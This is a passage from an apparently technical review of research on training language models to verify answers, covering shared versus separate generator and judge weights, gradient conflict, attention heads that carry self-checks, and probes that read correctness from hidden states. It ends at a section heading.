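Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that reads images and text, to judge whether a caption matches an image. Training starts from a correct caption. In one role, the model changes a single detail, such as "four divers" to "five divers". In its judging role, it gives a verdict on the altered caption and explains any mismatch. In a third role, it uses the explanation to repair the caption, and the judge then gives a verdict on the repair. Leaving out small penalties for long edits, the rewards are

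altering = 1.0 if the judge accepts the altered caption, plus 0.5 if it rejects the repair

repairing = 0.8 if the judge accepts the repair, plus 0.7 if its two verdicts differ

The judge's verdicts receive no reward, so the judge can improve only through the weights it shares with the other two roles. The table gives average scores on four groups of tests that measure only judging.

| Arrangement | Judging score |
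|---|---|
| Before training | 83.22 |
| All weights shared | 86.85 |
| Shared base, one adapter per role | 86.41 |
| Frozen outside judge | 86.07 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model as judge | 85.12 |

Full sharing scored highest, but its lead of 0.44 points over adapters is weak evidence that it works better. When Huang and colleagues repeated the fully shared training three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.27. If adapter scores vary as much, two single runs would often differ by 0.44 points by chance.

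It is also unclear how separate the adapters made the roles. A judging adapter that receives no reward gets no training signal, and a judge with unchanged weights would still score 83.22. Training must therefore have changed the judge somehow, perhaps by updating the shared base. In that case, the experiment compares sharing all the weights with sharing most of them.

The rows with frozen judges are more informative because the model in training practised only altering and repairing captions, while a frozen model supplied the verdicts. Its judging score still rose by 1.9 points with verdicts from the starting model and by 2.9 with verdicts from the outside judge. Practice at writing therefore improved judging, but these writing tasks are unusually close to judging because repairing a caption requires finding what is wrong with it.

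Full sharing beat the frozen copy by 1.73 points, a difference probably too large to be chance. But the frozen outside judge closed more than half of that gap. Much of the benefit of sharing may therefore come from better verdicts as training goes on, and a separate judge that kept improving might work as well as a shared one.

Somewhat surprisingly, this training worked even though its rewards favoured leniency, as they did in *Soft-SVeRL*. If the repair succeeds, the two writing roles receive a total reward of 1.5 with an accurate judge and 1.8 with a judge that approves everything. On a fixed set of captions with outside labels, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, and the share of faithful, minimal repairs rose from 55.2% to 73.4%. One likely reason for the improvement is that training never reinforced the verdicts directly.

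### A judge trained apart from its generator

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use separate weights for the judge and the generator. Both start as copies of the same model, either Qwen3-8B or a version of it already trained on answers, and are then trained separately. At test time, the generator writes a solution, and the judge either accepts it or explains what is wrong so that the generator can revise it. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

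An answer key shows that a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan therefore train the judge with a copy of the same model that is also given a correct reference solution. The judge writes feedback on a solution, the copy computes its own probabilities for each token of that feedback, and training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's. The method works because comparing a solution with a correct one is easier than finding the mistake unaided. The judge also receives a reward when its verdict matches the answer key.

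The tests use two sets of about 150 competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts on the "Hard" set, and on the "Hardest" set it failed all 32 attempts that the researchers used to sort the problems. With the generator unchanged, final accuracy on the Hard set was 20.6% with an untrained copy of the model as judge and 27.4% with the trained judge. On the Hardest set, accuracy with the trained judge was 5.5%.

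The judge can be smaller than the generator. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 26.4% on the Hard set, a point below its score with the 8-billion-parameter judge. Without training, the smaller judge was no better than the generator judging its own answers.

Wu and Raghunathan trained a generator with an answer key until it stopped improving, then had it judge its own solutions. It was only slightly better at this than the original Qwen3-8B. Training a copy of the generator specifically to judge brought substantial further gains, so judging can improve well beyond what answer training provides. But the judge's training also used reference solutions, which may have taught it some mathematics as well as how to find errors. Testing how well the trained judge solves problems would help to distinguish the two.

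### What remains when the judge is removed

In a further experiment, Wu and Raghunathan froze the trained judge and continued to train the generator inside the loop, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. In tests without any judge, the accuracy of the generator's first answers rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard set. Continuing the ordinary answer training for the same number of steps brought no gain.

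The judge here was frozen and separate from the generator, so practice at judging could not have improved the generator through shared weights. The judge affected the generator only through the text of its feedback. Judging can thus help a model learn to answer even when the two jobs share no trainable weights. In the earlier experiments, where a model trained on both jobs became better at answering, some of the improvement could have come from the training data that judging produces rather than from overlap between the two abilities.

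Wu and Raghunathan also let a generator judge its own solutions in the loop, without a separate judge or reference solutions. The table averages the two sets of problems.

| Generator's training | First answer | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, judging itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the separate judge | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When the generator judged its own answers, its first answers improved about four fifths as much as they did with a separate judge. The separate judge's advantage was 1.4 points on first answers and 3.9 points after 20 rounds. Neither difference can be attributed to separate weights, because the separate judge was also trained on reference solutions and added 8 billion parameters. A fairer comparison would give the generator's own weights the same judge training.

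The reason first answers improved is also uncertain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from a diagnosis of one's errors teaches more general reasoning skills. A simpler possibility is that revision produces more correct answers to reward. The model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail, and revision makes such groups rarer. If revision raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 15%, the share of groups that fail completely falls from about 66% to 27%. One could test the two explanations by training a generator in a loop where the only feedback is that its answer is wrong.

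They did use such a message at test time. When the verdicts came from the answer key, the untrained judge's comments raised final accuracy on the Hard set by 5.2 points over the bare message, and the trained judge's comments added another 3.2. So training made the judge better at explaining errors, apart from any improvement in its verdicts.

### A judging adapter on a frozen generator

Fully separating generation from judging takes a lot of resources because it requires a second model. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead froze the generator and trained only an adapter and a small output head for judging, which together have about 1% as many weights as the generator. The adapter is active only when the model judges, so learning to judge cannot change its answers.

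Their generators are masked diffusion models, unlike the policies in the other experiments. A masked diffusion model starts with a response of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, instead of always writing the next token. The judge scores the response after each block of 32 tokens. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives for that block and keeps the highest-scoring of the five versions.

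Oh and colleagues trained the judge on the generator's own responses to 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems, with each response labelled only by whether its final answer was right. They then compared the judge with other ways to decide when to rewrite a block, using the same generator and limit on rewrites. The generator solved 68.7% of the test problems without rewriting.

| Signal used to judge a block | Problems solved |
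|---|---|
| The generator's answer when asked "Yes" or "No" | 67.9% |
| The generator's confidence in its tokens | 72.2% |
| Trained output head, no adapter | 74.2% |
| Trained output head and adapter | 78.8% |

The generator's stated verdicts were useless for this purpose, but adding a small output head and adapter to the same weights produced a good judge. The output head alone added 5.5 points, so the generator's hidden states already contained some of the information needed for judging. The adapter, which can change those hidden states, added another 4.6 points.

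The judge also seems to have learned something more general than how to recognise good answers to grade-school problems. Without further training, it picked a correct response 49.2% of the time when choosing among four responses to three-number Countdown puzzles. A random choice would have been right 33.7% of the time and a perfect one 49.8%, since some groups contained no correct response. The judge gave its scores without writing any reasoning, so it could not have solved the puzzles again in writing.

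This is a strong form of separate trainability, because judging improved while the answering weights stayed exactly the same. It is weaker evidence about abilities, since freezing the generator guaranteed that answering would not change. It also doesn't show whether separation was necessary. Testing that would require training Oh and colleagues' generator to do both jobs with the same weights. A test that takes less compute would be to leave the judging adapter on while the model writes. If its answers got much worse, the changes that help judging would be harmful to answering. If they improved, the two jobs would have more in common than the use of a separate adapter suggests.

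### Indirect evidence from other pairs of roles

Two experiments compare shared and separate weights more directly, in systems that answer questions by searching for information. They reach opposite results, and they are only indirect evidence because neither pairs a solver with a judge of its answers.

Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained Qwen3-8B as a searcher, which collects documents, and an answerer, which reads them and may decline to answer if it considers them insufficient. The version with one adapter for both roles did slightly better early in training, but the version with separate adapters later overtook it and kept widening its lead. The answerer's decision whether to answer is a kind of verdict, but it concerns the searcher's documents, and in both versions the same adapter makes that decision and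 produces the answer.

*IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and separate weights for a planner, which decides what to search for next, and a synthesiser, which adds the findings to a running summary. One Qwen3-8B model trained for both roles averaged 44.1% on five sets of search questions, while two copies, each trained for one role, averaged 40.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the roles benefit from common skills such as assessing evidence. However, three of the five sets have only about 100 questions each, so the largest difference, six points, is about six questions.

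The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Searcher and answerer | Planner and synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| Better arrangement | Separate, late in training | Shared |
| Training | Rewards, up to 500 steps | Imitation, four passes over the data |
| Data | New outputs sampled throughout | About 87,000 fixed examples |
| Weights trained | Adapters on a frozen model | The full model |
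| Total when separate | About the same as when shared | Twice as many |

The shared model probably did better mainly because it had more training data. The total amount of data was fixed, so when the planner and synthesiser were separate models, each saw only its own role's examples, about half of the total. The shared model could learn from all of them. Wu and colleagues describe the two arrangements as having the same total parameter budget, but the separate version used two 8-billion-parameter models and the shared version used one. The separate version did worse despite having twice as many parameters, which makes the shortage of data a more plausible cause. Giving each separate model twice as many examples of its own role would test this.

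Training the searcher and answerer produces new examples, so data is less scarce and specialisation has more time to improve results. The shared adapter had a rank of 64 (a measure of its size) and the dedicated adapters had a rank of 32 each, so the two setups were about equal in total size. Each role eventually did better with its own adapter than with the shared one, despite having half the trainable weights.

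However, the learning rates also differed. The shared adapter trained at 10⁻⁵, while the dedicated searcher trained at a fifth of that rate, which Park and colleagues chose to keep training stable. The lower rate alone could explain why the dedicated version started behind, and the smaller updates might explain why it finished ahead. The two curves cross, but this is therefore weak evidence that sharing weights helps the roles early in training and hinders them later.

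### Do conflicting gradients explain interference?

Park and colleagues attribute the late advantage of dedicated adapters to less interference between the objectives of answering and judging. Researchers often explain such interference by conflicting gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients for answering and judging point in opposing directions, a step that improves one will harm the other.

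A little algebra shows that conflict need not cause harm. Let g_A and g_J be the gradients for answering and judging, and let θ be the angle between them. One small step of size η on both losses together changes the judging loss by approximately

−η |g_J|² (1 + r cos θ), where r = |g_A| / |g_J|

If the gradients are equally long and cos θ is −0.2, judging improves 80% as fast as it would without the answering gradient. The step makes judging worse only if r cos θ is below −1, which at this angle requires the answering gradient to be more than five times as long as the judging gradient. The formula describes only a single step, whereas a finished model results from hundreds or thousands of steps.

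*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-Off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measures of gradient conflict predict how well a model learns two jobs. The task is a small artificial version of a problem from image-and-text models, which must both understand pictures and produce them. The pictures are 5×5 grids of coloured cells, and one transformer learns to produce a grid from a description and to answer questions about a grid, such as the colour of a cell. Of the 93 training runs, 63 form the main comparison, covering every combination of seven ways of merging the two jobs' gradients, three data mixtures and three random seeds.

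Measures of conflict taken a quarter of the way through training poorly predicted the final average accuracy on the two jobs. Among the standard measures of direction, the strongest rank correlation with that accuracy was 0.145, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table shows four of the seven methods as examples. Its second column gives the share of the model's eight groups of weights in which the gradients opposed each other at the end of training.

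| Method | Groups in conflict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42% | 81.4% |
| PCGrad | 64% | 82.0% |
| CAGrad | 71% | 81.8% |
| MGDA | 21% | 69.4% |

The method with the least conflict, MGDA, did much worse than the other three. It uses the shortest combination of the two gradients, which gives most of the weight to the shorter one. Here that was the gradient for producing grids. The model learned to produce them perfectly but answered only 39% of the questions.

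In another 12 runs, Jiang and colleagues removed varying amounts of the conflicting part of the grid-producing gradient. Conflict fell steadily as they removed more, but the trade-off between the two jobs stayed flat. These runs are better evidence than the correlations because they change the conflict directly.

The audit does not rule out a moderate effect. One measure, the size of the conflict, had a correlation of −0.20 with final accuracy (95% interval −0.46 to 0.08). In the layer-by-layer analysis, one block reached −0.36 with an interval that excluded zero, but one such result could easily arise by chance among so many tests. The model is also tiny, and answering questions about a grid differs from judging whether an answer is right. The audit shows that a measured conflict is a poor reason to separate the weights. Most importantly, though, every run shared all its weights between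 the jobs, so the audit cannot show whether separating them would have helped.

Roles can also interfere through their rewards, and fixing that may not require separate weights. After the imitation stage, Wu and colleagues trained the shared planner and synthesiser with rewards for correct final answers and for the quality of each step. The model scored 47.2% when each output's reward was compared with the average across both roles, and 50.7% when it was compared with the average for its own role. If planning steps earn 1.2 on average and summaries 0.8, comparing both with a joint average of 1.0 reinforces ordinary plans and discourages ordinary summaries, whatever the angle between the two roles' gradients. The gain of 3.5 points is as large as the difference between shared and separate weights in the same paper. In *PAG*, where one model answers and then judges, separate averages made much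 less difference, possibly because both roles earned rewards on the same scale of 0 to 1.

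## Attention heads that carry the check in a number puzzle

A model that shares all its weights between answering and judging may still use some of them for only one of the two jobs. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, searched for such weights in a model that solves a single kind of number puzzle. They found that without three particular attention heads, out of 576, the model rejects its own correct solutions.

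### A puzzle with its target in the prompt

In CountDown, the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on this puzzle by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a right final answer and another for keeping to the required format. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the trained model made five attempts:

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Verdict |
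|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 ÷ 20 | 28 | this works |

Reward training tends to make a model's outputs less varied. This is usually a drawback, but it helps here because the model labels every attempt either "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. The experimenters know exactly where each judgment happens and can compare hidden states from the same point in thousands of attempts. A general reasoning model might express the same judgment in many different ways, or not at all.

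The first row contains a mistake, since 40 − 14 − 20 is 6, not −10, but the verdict is still right because neither number is 28. In another published transcript, a similar mistake led the model to reject a correct solution. The numbers were 3, 87 and 38, and the target was 46. The model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46, but calculated it as 113 and wrote "not 46". It seems to compare the number it has just written with the target without checking the arithmetic.

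### From the verdict back to layer 17

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe at each of the model's 36 layers to tell solved attempts from unsolved ones, using hidden states from just after the model had written a result. After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate. Adding a probe's "solved" direction to the hidden states in later layers could also make the model write that it had succeeded when it had failed. With a target of 46, for instance, it reached 52 and wrote that it had the answer. The evidence for this steering is only a few examples, not a systematic test.

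The probe directions then helped to identify which weights produce the verdict. The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Training fixes the vectors v, while the multipliers m depend on the current hidden state. In each layer, the researchers selected the 50 vectors closest to the "solved" direction and the 50 closest to the "unsolved" direction. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely. Some of the "solved" vectors promoted "yes", "correctly" and "isSuccess", a name from program code. The "unsolved" ones promoted words such as "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese.

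Setting the "solved" vectors to zero made the model less confident, but "this" remained the most likely next token on average. Setting the "unsolved" vectors to zero as well had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues explain that the "unsolved" vectors have small negative multipliers when an attempt succeeds. A vector that promotes "failed" can promote "successful" when its sign is reversed, so these vectors also contribute a little to a favourable verdict.

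Only attention heads can bring the target from the prompt to the place where the model judges its answer. When the model had just written a correct result, 33 of the 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target. All but one of these heads were in the first 22 layers, while the interpretable "solved" vectors were mostly in the second half of the model.

To rank the 33 heads, the researchers calculated how strongly each one could activate the "solved" vectors. A vector's multiplier for a hidden state x is

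m(x) = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are learned weights, and σ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones. In simplified form, a head's score is the same quantity with the head's output weights h in place of x, averaged over N "solved" vectors:

score(head) = (1/N) Σ σ(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h)

This score uses only the weights and doesn't require running the model on any text. It ignores interactions between heads and any processing between the head and the feed-forward block. The researchers then switched off heads in order of score until the model failed to recognise any of its correct solutions. With N set to 200, they had to switch off three heads, all in layer 17.

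The count of three heads depends on N. It took 15 heads with N at 50 and 12 with N at 300. When heads were ranked only by their attention to the target, it took eight. The same three heads mostly recur across the seven sets that Lee and colleagues list, with one in all seven and the other two in six each. The researchers describe the three as a critical component but do not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

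### Rejecting correct solutions

The main test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. The model wrote 100 tokens for each, and the researchers switched off the chosen heads whenever a verdict was due. Whether they switched off all 33 heads or only the three, the model rejected nearly all of its correct solutions and kept searching. As controls, they switched off 33 or three randomly selected heads and averaged the results over five draws of each size. Neither control made the model fail nearly every time. Switching off the three chosen heads also reduced the multipliers of most of the top "solved" vectors to around zero or below, which supports the proposed route from the heads to the verdict.

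The comparison with random heads is somewhat biased in favor of the three heads. The researchers stopped removing heads only when the verdicts failed almost every time, but they did no such search for the random sets. A stricter control would run the same search on heads that do not attend to the target.

Every test case contained a correct solution, so the results don't show how the model judges wrong attempts without these heads. It may label every attempt wrong, because most attempts at a puzzle fail and "not" is a reasonable default when the model no longer has access to the target. In that case, the heads supply a number needed for the comparison, which may happen elsewhere.

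The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model can still produce answers without these heads. The model still wrote correct expressions, because the researchers counted a failure only when it had found a solution and rejected it. But by their stated procedure, they turned the heads off only when a verdict was due, leaving them on while the model composed its attempts. This design protected answering, much as freezing the generator did for Oh and colleagues. A proper test would keep the heads off throughout and use a program to count the correct expressions among the model's attempts. Correct expressions might well become rarer, since choosing promising combinations also requires knowing the target.

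The model's puzzle score would be misleading in such a test. A model that never writes "this works" may never submit an answer, so its score could fall to zero even if it proposed as many correct expressions as before.

### Before training and in a larger model

Before the reward training, Qwen2.5-3B could solve CountDown puzzles in the same format if the prompt included five worked examples. When Lee and colleagues switched off the 33 heads in this base model, it also rejected nearly all of its correct solutions, though it sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Switching off only the three heads had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads.

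The same 33 heads mattered before and after training, which is good evidence that the mechanism already existed. The evidence that training concentrated it is weaker, because the researchers chose the three heads by testing them on the trained model. Those heads would probably work best there even if the mechanism was equally concentrated in both models. Running the same search on the base model would settle this. If the base model needed 20 heads where the trained model needs three, training must have concentrated the mechanism.

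In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, the check was much harder to disable. The researchers lowered the attention threshold to 5% to allow for the longer prompt, which selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads, and then narrowed these to 351. With those 351 disabled, the model at first rejected nearly every correct solution, but it usually then wrote "Wait", restated the expression and accepted it.

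Lee and colleagues take these recoveries as a sign of a larger verification circuit. A simpler possibility is that the model made the same check a second time. If the heads were again off only when a verdict was due, they would have been working normally when the model wrote "Wait". Keeping them off for the rest of the output would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, 351 heads are 18% of the model's total, which is not a small component.

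### What post-training adds

Other work suggests that training uses what a base model already has. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning to try another. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning texts, averaged its hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the average over all the text. This gave a direction associated with being about to backtrack.

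Adding this direction to the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base, made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model therefore already represents something that the reasoning model uses as a cue to reconsider. It is less clear what the direction represents, since it was also present at many points where the model did not backtrack. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model.

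The word "wait" does not always start a check either. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compares the same reasoning model with its base version and finds a small set of internal features that make the word more or less likely. Some lead to double-checking, but others lead the model to start again, recall prior knowledge or express uncertainty.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which attention heads become active during post-training. They compared the model's circuits, the small sets of components and connections that account for a given behaviour, before and after training. Imitating worked reasoning added many heads, most of which stayed active until the end of training. GRPO added relatively few, and their number rose and fell with the reward. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts existing mechanisms, while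 imitation adds more new ones.

The researchers tested what the new heads do by switching off five to ten of them in two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | 1.5B, intact | 1.5B, heads off | 7B, intact | 7B, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 18.6 | 17.1 | 35.3 | 35.8 |
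| AMC (mathematics) | 66.2 | 59.0 | 81.9 | 78.3 |

The smaller model did worse on all four tests, but the larger one improved on three. On AIME 2024, the smaller model solved one fewer problem and the larger one solved four more. Switching off heads involved in answering trivia questions hurt the smaller model far more, reducing all four scores to zero. The larger model again lost little or improved.

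The method may also have found heads that control style. Park and colleagues identified the circuits by contrasting the openings of answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" from an ordinary one. A head that helps produce a chatty opening could therefore count as a reasoning head. They did not test checking separately from solving, so their results show how training changes which heads are active, but not whether any of them specialise in verification.

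### Sums that a model can do but doesn't check

CountDown gives the model a correct number to compare with. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which the model would have to compute that number itself. They gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether the reasoning was valid. A correct solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The researchers created errors by changing the result of the sum, the final answer, or both to 16.

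All four models completed the sums with 100% accuracy. The table shows how well they judged the solutions. A model got credit only if it rejected the wrong version of a solution and accepted the correct one.

| Model | Produces the sum | Judges correctly, error in the sum only | Judges correctly, same error in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 100% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
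| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 100% | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models were fairly good at detecting that 16 and 13 disagree, but usually missed that 5 + 8 is not 16 when the solution gave 16 twice. A latent solver judges a solution by solving the problem again, so one that always added correctly would reject every wrong sum. These models were asked for an immediate verdict and evidently reached it another way.

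Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdicts to what they call consistency heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one such head, in layer 12 of 28, attends strongly from the digits of the final answer to the matching digits of the sum. When the second digits differ, that attention largely disappears. Heads like this can detect a mismatch between two written numbers, but not whether either number is correct.

The models compute the sum mostly in higher layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct result from the hidden states only in those layers, which come after the consistency heads. A head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the correct sum is available too late for this comparison. The transformer architecture allows a similar head in layer 25, so the limitation comes from what these models learned.

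To test this explanation, the researchers moved the result from an upper layer to an early one. After "5 + 8 = 1", Qwen2.5-1.5B predicts the next digit, so its upper layers should contain information about the 3 in 13. The researchers added the hidden state from layer 22 at this point to layer 1 at the next token, where the solution had a 6. Accuracy on solutions with the same error in both places rose by about 81 percentage points. The gain was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly, so the added information did not simply make the model reject everything.

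The comparison between models only partly fits the explanation. Phi-3-Mini was the best at catching repeated errors, and its middle layers most clearly contained the correct sum. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the worst at catching them, even though probes on its middle layers were moderately accurate too.

Written reasoning may help a judge much as this intervention does. If the model first writes "5 + 8 = 13", the correct sum becomes part of the text, where even the earliest layers can use it. The consistency heads could then compare 13 with 16. This could be one reason Song and colleagues found that immediate and reasoned verdicts on the same answers were only weakly related.

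A further experiment shows that the consistency heads influence the verdict. The researchers took the heads' attention patterns from solutions with a visible mismatch, magnified them about threefold, and inserted them into solutions that gave the wrong number twice. All four models then rejected more of these solutions. But the two numbers matched, so the models reached the right verdict because of a false signal of a mismatch, and the experiment did not make them better at finding arithmetic errors.

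Bertolazzi and colleagues call computing and checking "structurally dissociated", meaning that the main components for each are in different layers. This is weaker than a double dissociation, because they did not test whether the model could still add with the consistency heads switched off, or still notice mismatched numbers with the addition components switched off. Switching off the consistency heads would probably leave addition intact, since the model can complete a sum before there is a second number to compare. But that result would only separate addition from number matching, which is a small part of judging a solution.

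The heads in the CountDown model appear to do a similar job. In the transcript where the model calculated 113 and rejected a correct expression, it made the kind of mistake one would expect from a check that only compares written numbers. Lee and colleagues distinguish such checks, which use information in the prompt, from checks that require the model's own knowledge. They suspect that both use similar internal signals, but they tested only checks that use information in the prompt.

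### Judging without a target in the prompt

To check an answer to a trivia question, a model must use its own knowledge, because the prompt contains nothing to compare the answer with. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered such questions and then judged its answers in a new prompt. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

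To find where the model holds the information for this judgment, the researchers erased the answer by replacing its tokens with averages. They used d′, a statistic that is zero at chance, to measure how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. Erasing the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered essentially all of the lost ability, and restoring the line break after the answer at layer 30 recovered about 74%.

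Yet removing only the information at the line break, while leaving the answer in place, hardly changed the model's judging. Removing the information at the last answer token in layer 22 eliminated the model's ability to judge. In layer 27, removing it at both positions reduced d′ to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the last answer token alone. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping copies of the same information.

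Such redundancy complicates the search for a double dissociation. If switching off a component harms answering but leaves judging intact, the component may still contribute to judging while another compensates for its loss. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the model had written its answers before the interventions began, so the experiment doesn't test their effect on answering.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) tested what else a model loses along with its judgment. They studied five models on tasks such as judging a sentence's grammar, the similarity of two sentences or the quality of a reply. Each task came in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a choice of labels such as "Yes" and "No". The researchers call the components that contributed in both formats a latent evaluator. Other components,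 mostly in the last layers, turned the evaluator's result into the required format.

This separation could help show whether a model has lost an ability or only the format for its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Feldhus and colleagues copied the latent evaluator's activity from a prompt that called for five stars into one that called for "No". The verdict became positive in at least 99% of cases on three of the tasks. In the other models, the same transfer usually changed far fewer verdicts. They attribute this to the formatting components, but acknowledge that the evaluator's activity may depend on the format in those cases.

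Gradually removing parts of the latent evaluator eventually made the ratings collapse in four of the models. The researchers then switched off the whole evaluator and tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions and CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims. As a control, they switched off equally large random sets of components. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Medicine: intact | Evaluator off | Random set off | Claims: intact | Evaluator off | Random set off |
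|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% | 78.5% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% | 80.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% | 87.0% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluator is fairly specialised in every model except Gemma-3-12B, because removing it usually did less damage than removing a random set. This is a low standard for the two smallest models, since removing the random sets reduced them to guessing. Both still lost about 30 points on the medical questions when the evaluator was removed. The random sets also weren't matched by layer. If they included more of the early layers, which all later layers depend on, removing them would do more damage regardless of what the evaluator does. The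 evidence is clearer for the two largest models, which kept nearly all their accuracy on both tests without the evaluator.

But deciding whether a claim is true is also verification, and Qwen2.5-7B judged factual claims as well as before even though it could no longer rate text properly. So the latent evaluator may mainly rate qualities such as grammar and similarity, and contribute little to deciding whether an answer is correct. Judging could then consist of several abilities, some of which differ from each other at least as much as they differ from answering.

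The same study comes closest to showing that a model can still produce answers without a judging component. In an additional test, the models had to complete factual sentences without being given candidate answers. Removing the latent evaluator reduced recall in both Gemma models but not in the Qwen or Llama models. Completing a sentence with a name does require producing an answer, but it is much simpler than solving a problem in several steps.

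A double dissociation would also need the opposite result, in which switching off a component makes a model's solutions worse but leaves its verdicts on a fixed set of solutions just as accurate. None of these experiments includes that result. It may be hard to find if the same heads both produce and judge answers, and *COMPASS* (2026) gives some reason to expect that they do. Its method finds a direction in the hidden states that separates a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, then identifies the few heads that carry this signal to the output. It steers those heads with the aim of improving the model's reasoning, so a signal about whether an answer is correct may also help the model produce correct answers.

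## Reading correctness from a model's hidden states

Probing leaves a model intact, unlike switching off attention heads. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer that a model reaches partway through its reasoning is correct. The probes did well on mathematics, and the researchers concluded that reasoning models encode a notion of correctness but fail to exploit it. If so, a model's hidden states can contain an accurate judgment of its answer even when the model doesn't write a verdict. But probes can also succeed for more mundane reasons, and later work has tested several.

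### From a reasoning trace to a score

Zhang and colleagues used QwQ-32B and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. They split each model's reasoning into paragraphs and began a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any intermediate answer from each chunk and checked it against the answer key. The researchers merged each chunk that had no answer with the nearest one that did. Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model gets 12, writes "Wait", tries another method and gets 15, then double-checks and gets 15 again. This gives three chunks, labelled wrong, right and right.

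For each chunk, the probe receives the last layer's hidden state at the last token, written e, and computes

p = σ( ReLU(e W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, σ again squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and training sets the W's and b's. In many cases a simpler probe did well enough with a single weighted sum of the numbers in e and no middle step. In those cases correctness is linearly decodable, meaning that one direction in the space of hidden states separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

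The results use two measures, ROC-AUC and calibration error. ROC-AUC, used earlier to measure separation, is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Calibration error groups answers with similar scores and averages the difference between each group's average score and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. If a probe has no calibration error, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right.

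### Transfer between subjects

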